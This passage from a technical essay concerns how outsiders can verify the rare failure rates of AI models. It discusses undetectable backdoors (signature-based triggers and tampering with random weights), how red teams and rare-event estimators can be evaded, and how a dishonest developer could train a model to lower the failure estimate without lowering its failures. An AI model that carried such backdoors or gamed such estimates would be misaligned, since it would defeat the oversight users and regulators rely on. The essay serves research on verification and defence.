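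They use these numbers for estimates, but a verifier could in principle use them to make secret members. It would privately draw harmful answers from the unsafe version and keep each with a probability proportional to $p(x)/q(x)$, so that the kept answers have the same relative frequencies as in the original model. For each kept answer, it would then pick a random seed that leads the original model to that answer, which is feasible if the software uses fresh random bits for every token instead of a short seed. This produces a uniformly random bad seed if the unsafe version gives every bad answer often enough. The bound doesn't cover bad answers that the unsafe version never gives, and a developer who builds that version can make it miss whatever the developer wants to hide. A verifier that trusts the unsafe version to cover every bad answer can calculate the failure rate from the same samples,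 without the developer's help.

Red teams, people or programs that attack a model to find its faults, are a third source. The examples they find are far from a uniform sample, because they favour attacks that are easy to think of. A developer who knows the red team's methods can run the same search and look for the secret example among its results. If the developer finds it, the verifier learns only that these methods turn up few different examples. A red team that works through the developer's server also leaves a record of every prompt, so it would have to run the model on its own machines to keep its examples secret.

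### Backdoors that nobody can find

Sometimes a verifier cannot find an example of a bad output. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a program for deciding on loans. The company hides a backdoor in the program and can then get any loan approved by slightly changing the application, for example the last digits of the amount.

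The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The company adds a signature check to the network. The check treats every input as a message followed by a possible signature, and overrides the network's output if the signature is valid. Anyone with the public key can recognise an input that triggers the override, but only someone with the secret key can make one.

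This set is huge but extremely sparse. If every 256-bit message has one valid 512-bit signature, there are $2^{256}$ triggers, but only one string in $2^{512}$ is a trigger. Checking membership is fast, but no verifier with realistic computing power can find a member, even if it can read the whole network. A developer who bought the network in good faith can't find one either, and so could not act as the prover in either set-size protocol.

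However, someone who reads the network might notice the signature check. The second construction prevents this for a simple type of network whose first layer has random weights. The company trains the network correctly on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. Adding a secret vector to any input then reverses the network's decision. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient program can tell such a network from a clean one, even when given all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. A drawback for the company is that a single altered input reveals the secret vector.

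An argument like Arnon and Rothblum's then also rules out some interactive proofs. Suppose clean networks had no inputs of this kind, and an honest developer could quickly convince a verifier of this using only the weights, the data and the random numbers. Anyone with this information could then run both sides of the proof and use the verdict to detect backdoors, which no efficient program can do. The argument doesn't apply to a prover with unlimited computing power, who can solve the lattice problems.

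A backdoored model can still fail very rarely in ordinary use. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the triggers must be vanishingly rare among normal inputs, since otherwise the network would do worse than a clean one on accuracy tests. Billions of test runs would therefore confirm the low failure rate. The danger is that the person with the key can cause a failure at will.

The verifier may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the network's output over slightly altered copies of each input, which works if the alterations are larger than the attacker's change. An attacker who knows how large the alterations will be can plan for them. Some further training by the customer may not help, since any network can be rebuilt to compute the same function with weights that the usual training method leaves unchanged. The developer could instead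 prove that it followed the agreed training procedure with random numbers it did not choose. This avoids having to count the model's bad inputs.

Researchers have since looked for limits to the threat. In 2025, Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan published methods for removing backdoors without detecting them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) studies backdoors that attackers plant by manipulating the training data. The 2022 paper had predicted that these would be detectable, because known statistical tests detect the traces that manipulated data leave in a network.

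### Estimating rare failures

Anyone with access to a model's weights can estimate its failure rate with far fewer runs than direct sampling takes, if they accept some assumptions. The most common method is importance sampling, which draws answers from a source that fails more often, such as an unsafe version of the model, and corrects for the difference in probability. If an answer has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in ten under the unsafe version, each occurrence counts as $10^{-5}$ of a failure. Angell and colleagues matched the results of 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples. They also found that rewording a request, without any intent to trick the model, could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude.

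Wu and Hilton estimated much lower rates, but on very small models with one to four layers. They drew random inputs of eight types, such as strings of English words or fragments of code, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token. They found the true probabilities with $2^{32}$ runs, about four billion, and chose tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They then allowed each estimation method only $2^{16}$, or 65,536, runs.

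Importance sampling gave the best results, but it has to find inputs that produce the token. Wu and Hilton's other approach, which does not need to find such inputs, splits the model's last activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines the first part from one run with the second part from another. This turns 65,536 real samples into about four billion artificial ones. The approach assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

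They illustrate the appeal of this approach with a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling estimates that output's probability as zero. Treating the outputs as random immediately gives a good estimate. Similarly, a search would find no triggers for the signature backdoor, but someone who recognised the signature check could work out how rare the triggers are.

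In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens in this test as well. They replace the search with a series of easier steps. A probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten, and at each step their method keeps the activations closest to the target and varies them slightly. This was usually more accurate than the older method of recombining activations, but recombining did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates, because it tends to overestimate.

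Newer methods for full answers have similar weaknesses. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that matters in the original, the correction factors become very large and the estimate can become unreliable. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model and shift their effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to turn out badly.

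Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the prompts they have tested to a much larger number of untested ones. They measure the probability that each prompt elicits the bad behaviour, then track how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and their method assumes that it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore about $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7 percent.

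In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of cases. They assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as later prompts, and point out that attackers may adapt.

These methods help an honest developer, or a regulator that runs them itself, but they don't stop a dishonest developer from reporting a misleading estimate. Here too, it is easier to prove that a rate is high than that it is low. If a critic uses importance sampling to argue that a failure rate is high, a verifier can check that the answers are bad and recompute their probabilities. If a developer reports a low estimate, the verifier can't tell whether failures are rare or the developer chose a sampling distribution that misses them. Wu and Hilton suggest making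 failures rarer by training models to lower the estimate. If the estimator misses some kinds of failure, a developer could use the same training to lower the estimate without lowering the failure rate.

### Proving each answer instead

A different approach is to catch bad answers as they appear, without estimating how many there are. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is correct. For example, a model that outputs 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 can also output the equation $4 \cdot 252 - 5 \cdot 198 = 18$. The verifier checks the equation and that 18 divides both numbers. The equation implies that any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides 18, so none is larger than 18.

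Soundness holds for every question and against every prover, so the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most $s$, however badly the model was trained. By contrast, the model's ability to prove its answers is guaranteed only on average. If it convinces the verifier on a share $\beta$ of typical questions, at least a share $\beta - s$ of its answers are correct. A summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* reports a 96 percent success rate for greatest common divisors.

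If users see only answers that pass, the risk per answer is at most $s$, even if the model has many bad seeds. A verifier can also reduce $s$ quickly by repeating the check. If one round misses a wrong answer half the time, 30 independent rounds all miss it less than once in 900 million attempts. To establish a similar failure rate by sampling, the verifier would need to run the model about a billion times. However, every answer needs its own proof, and users get no answer when the proof fails.

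The method also requires a precise definition of a correct answer and a verifier that people have written and analysed for that definition, both of which exist for arithmetic. For computer programs, software can prove that code meets a specification, but *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that if the model also writes the specification, the proof covers only the properties the model included. Specifications that are too weak do occur in practice. Nobody has a precise specification for harmlessness, and a correct answer to a question about explosives can still be dangerous.

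Some researchers therefore train the verifier as well. In prover–verifier games, one model learns to write solutions that another, weaker model can check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the first model's work between a fixed model that solves the problem and another that learns to turn the solution into a checkable one with the same answer. Soundness would require that no false proof can fool the trained verifier. Testing it on many false proofs doesn't establish this, because the ones that fool it may be too rare to turn up in the tests.
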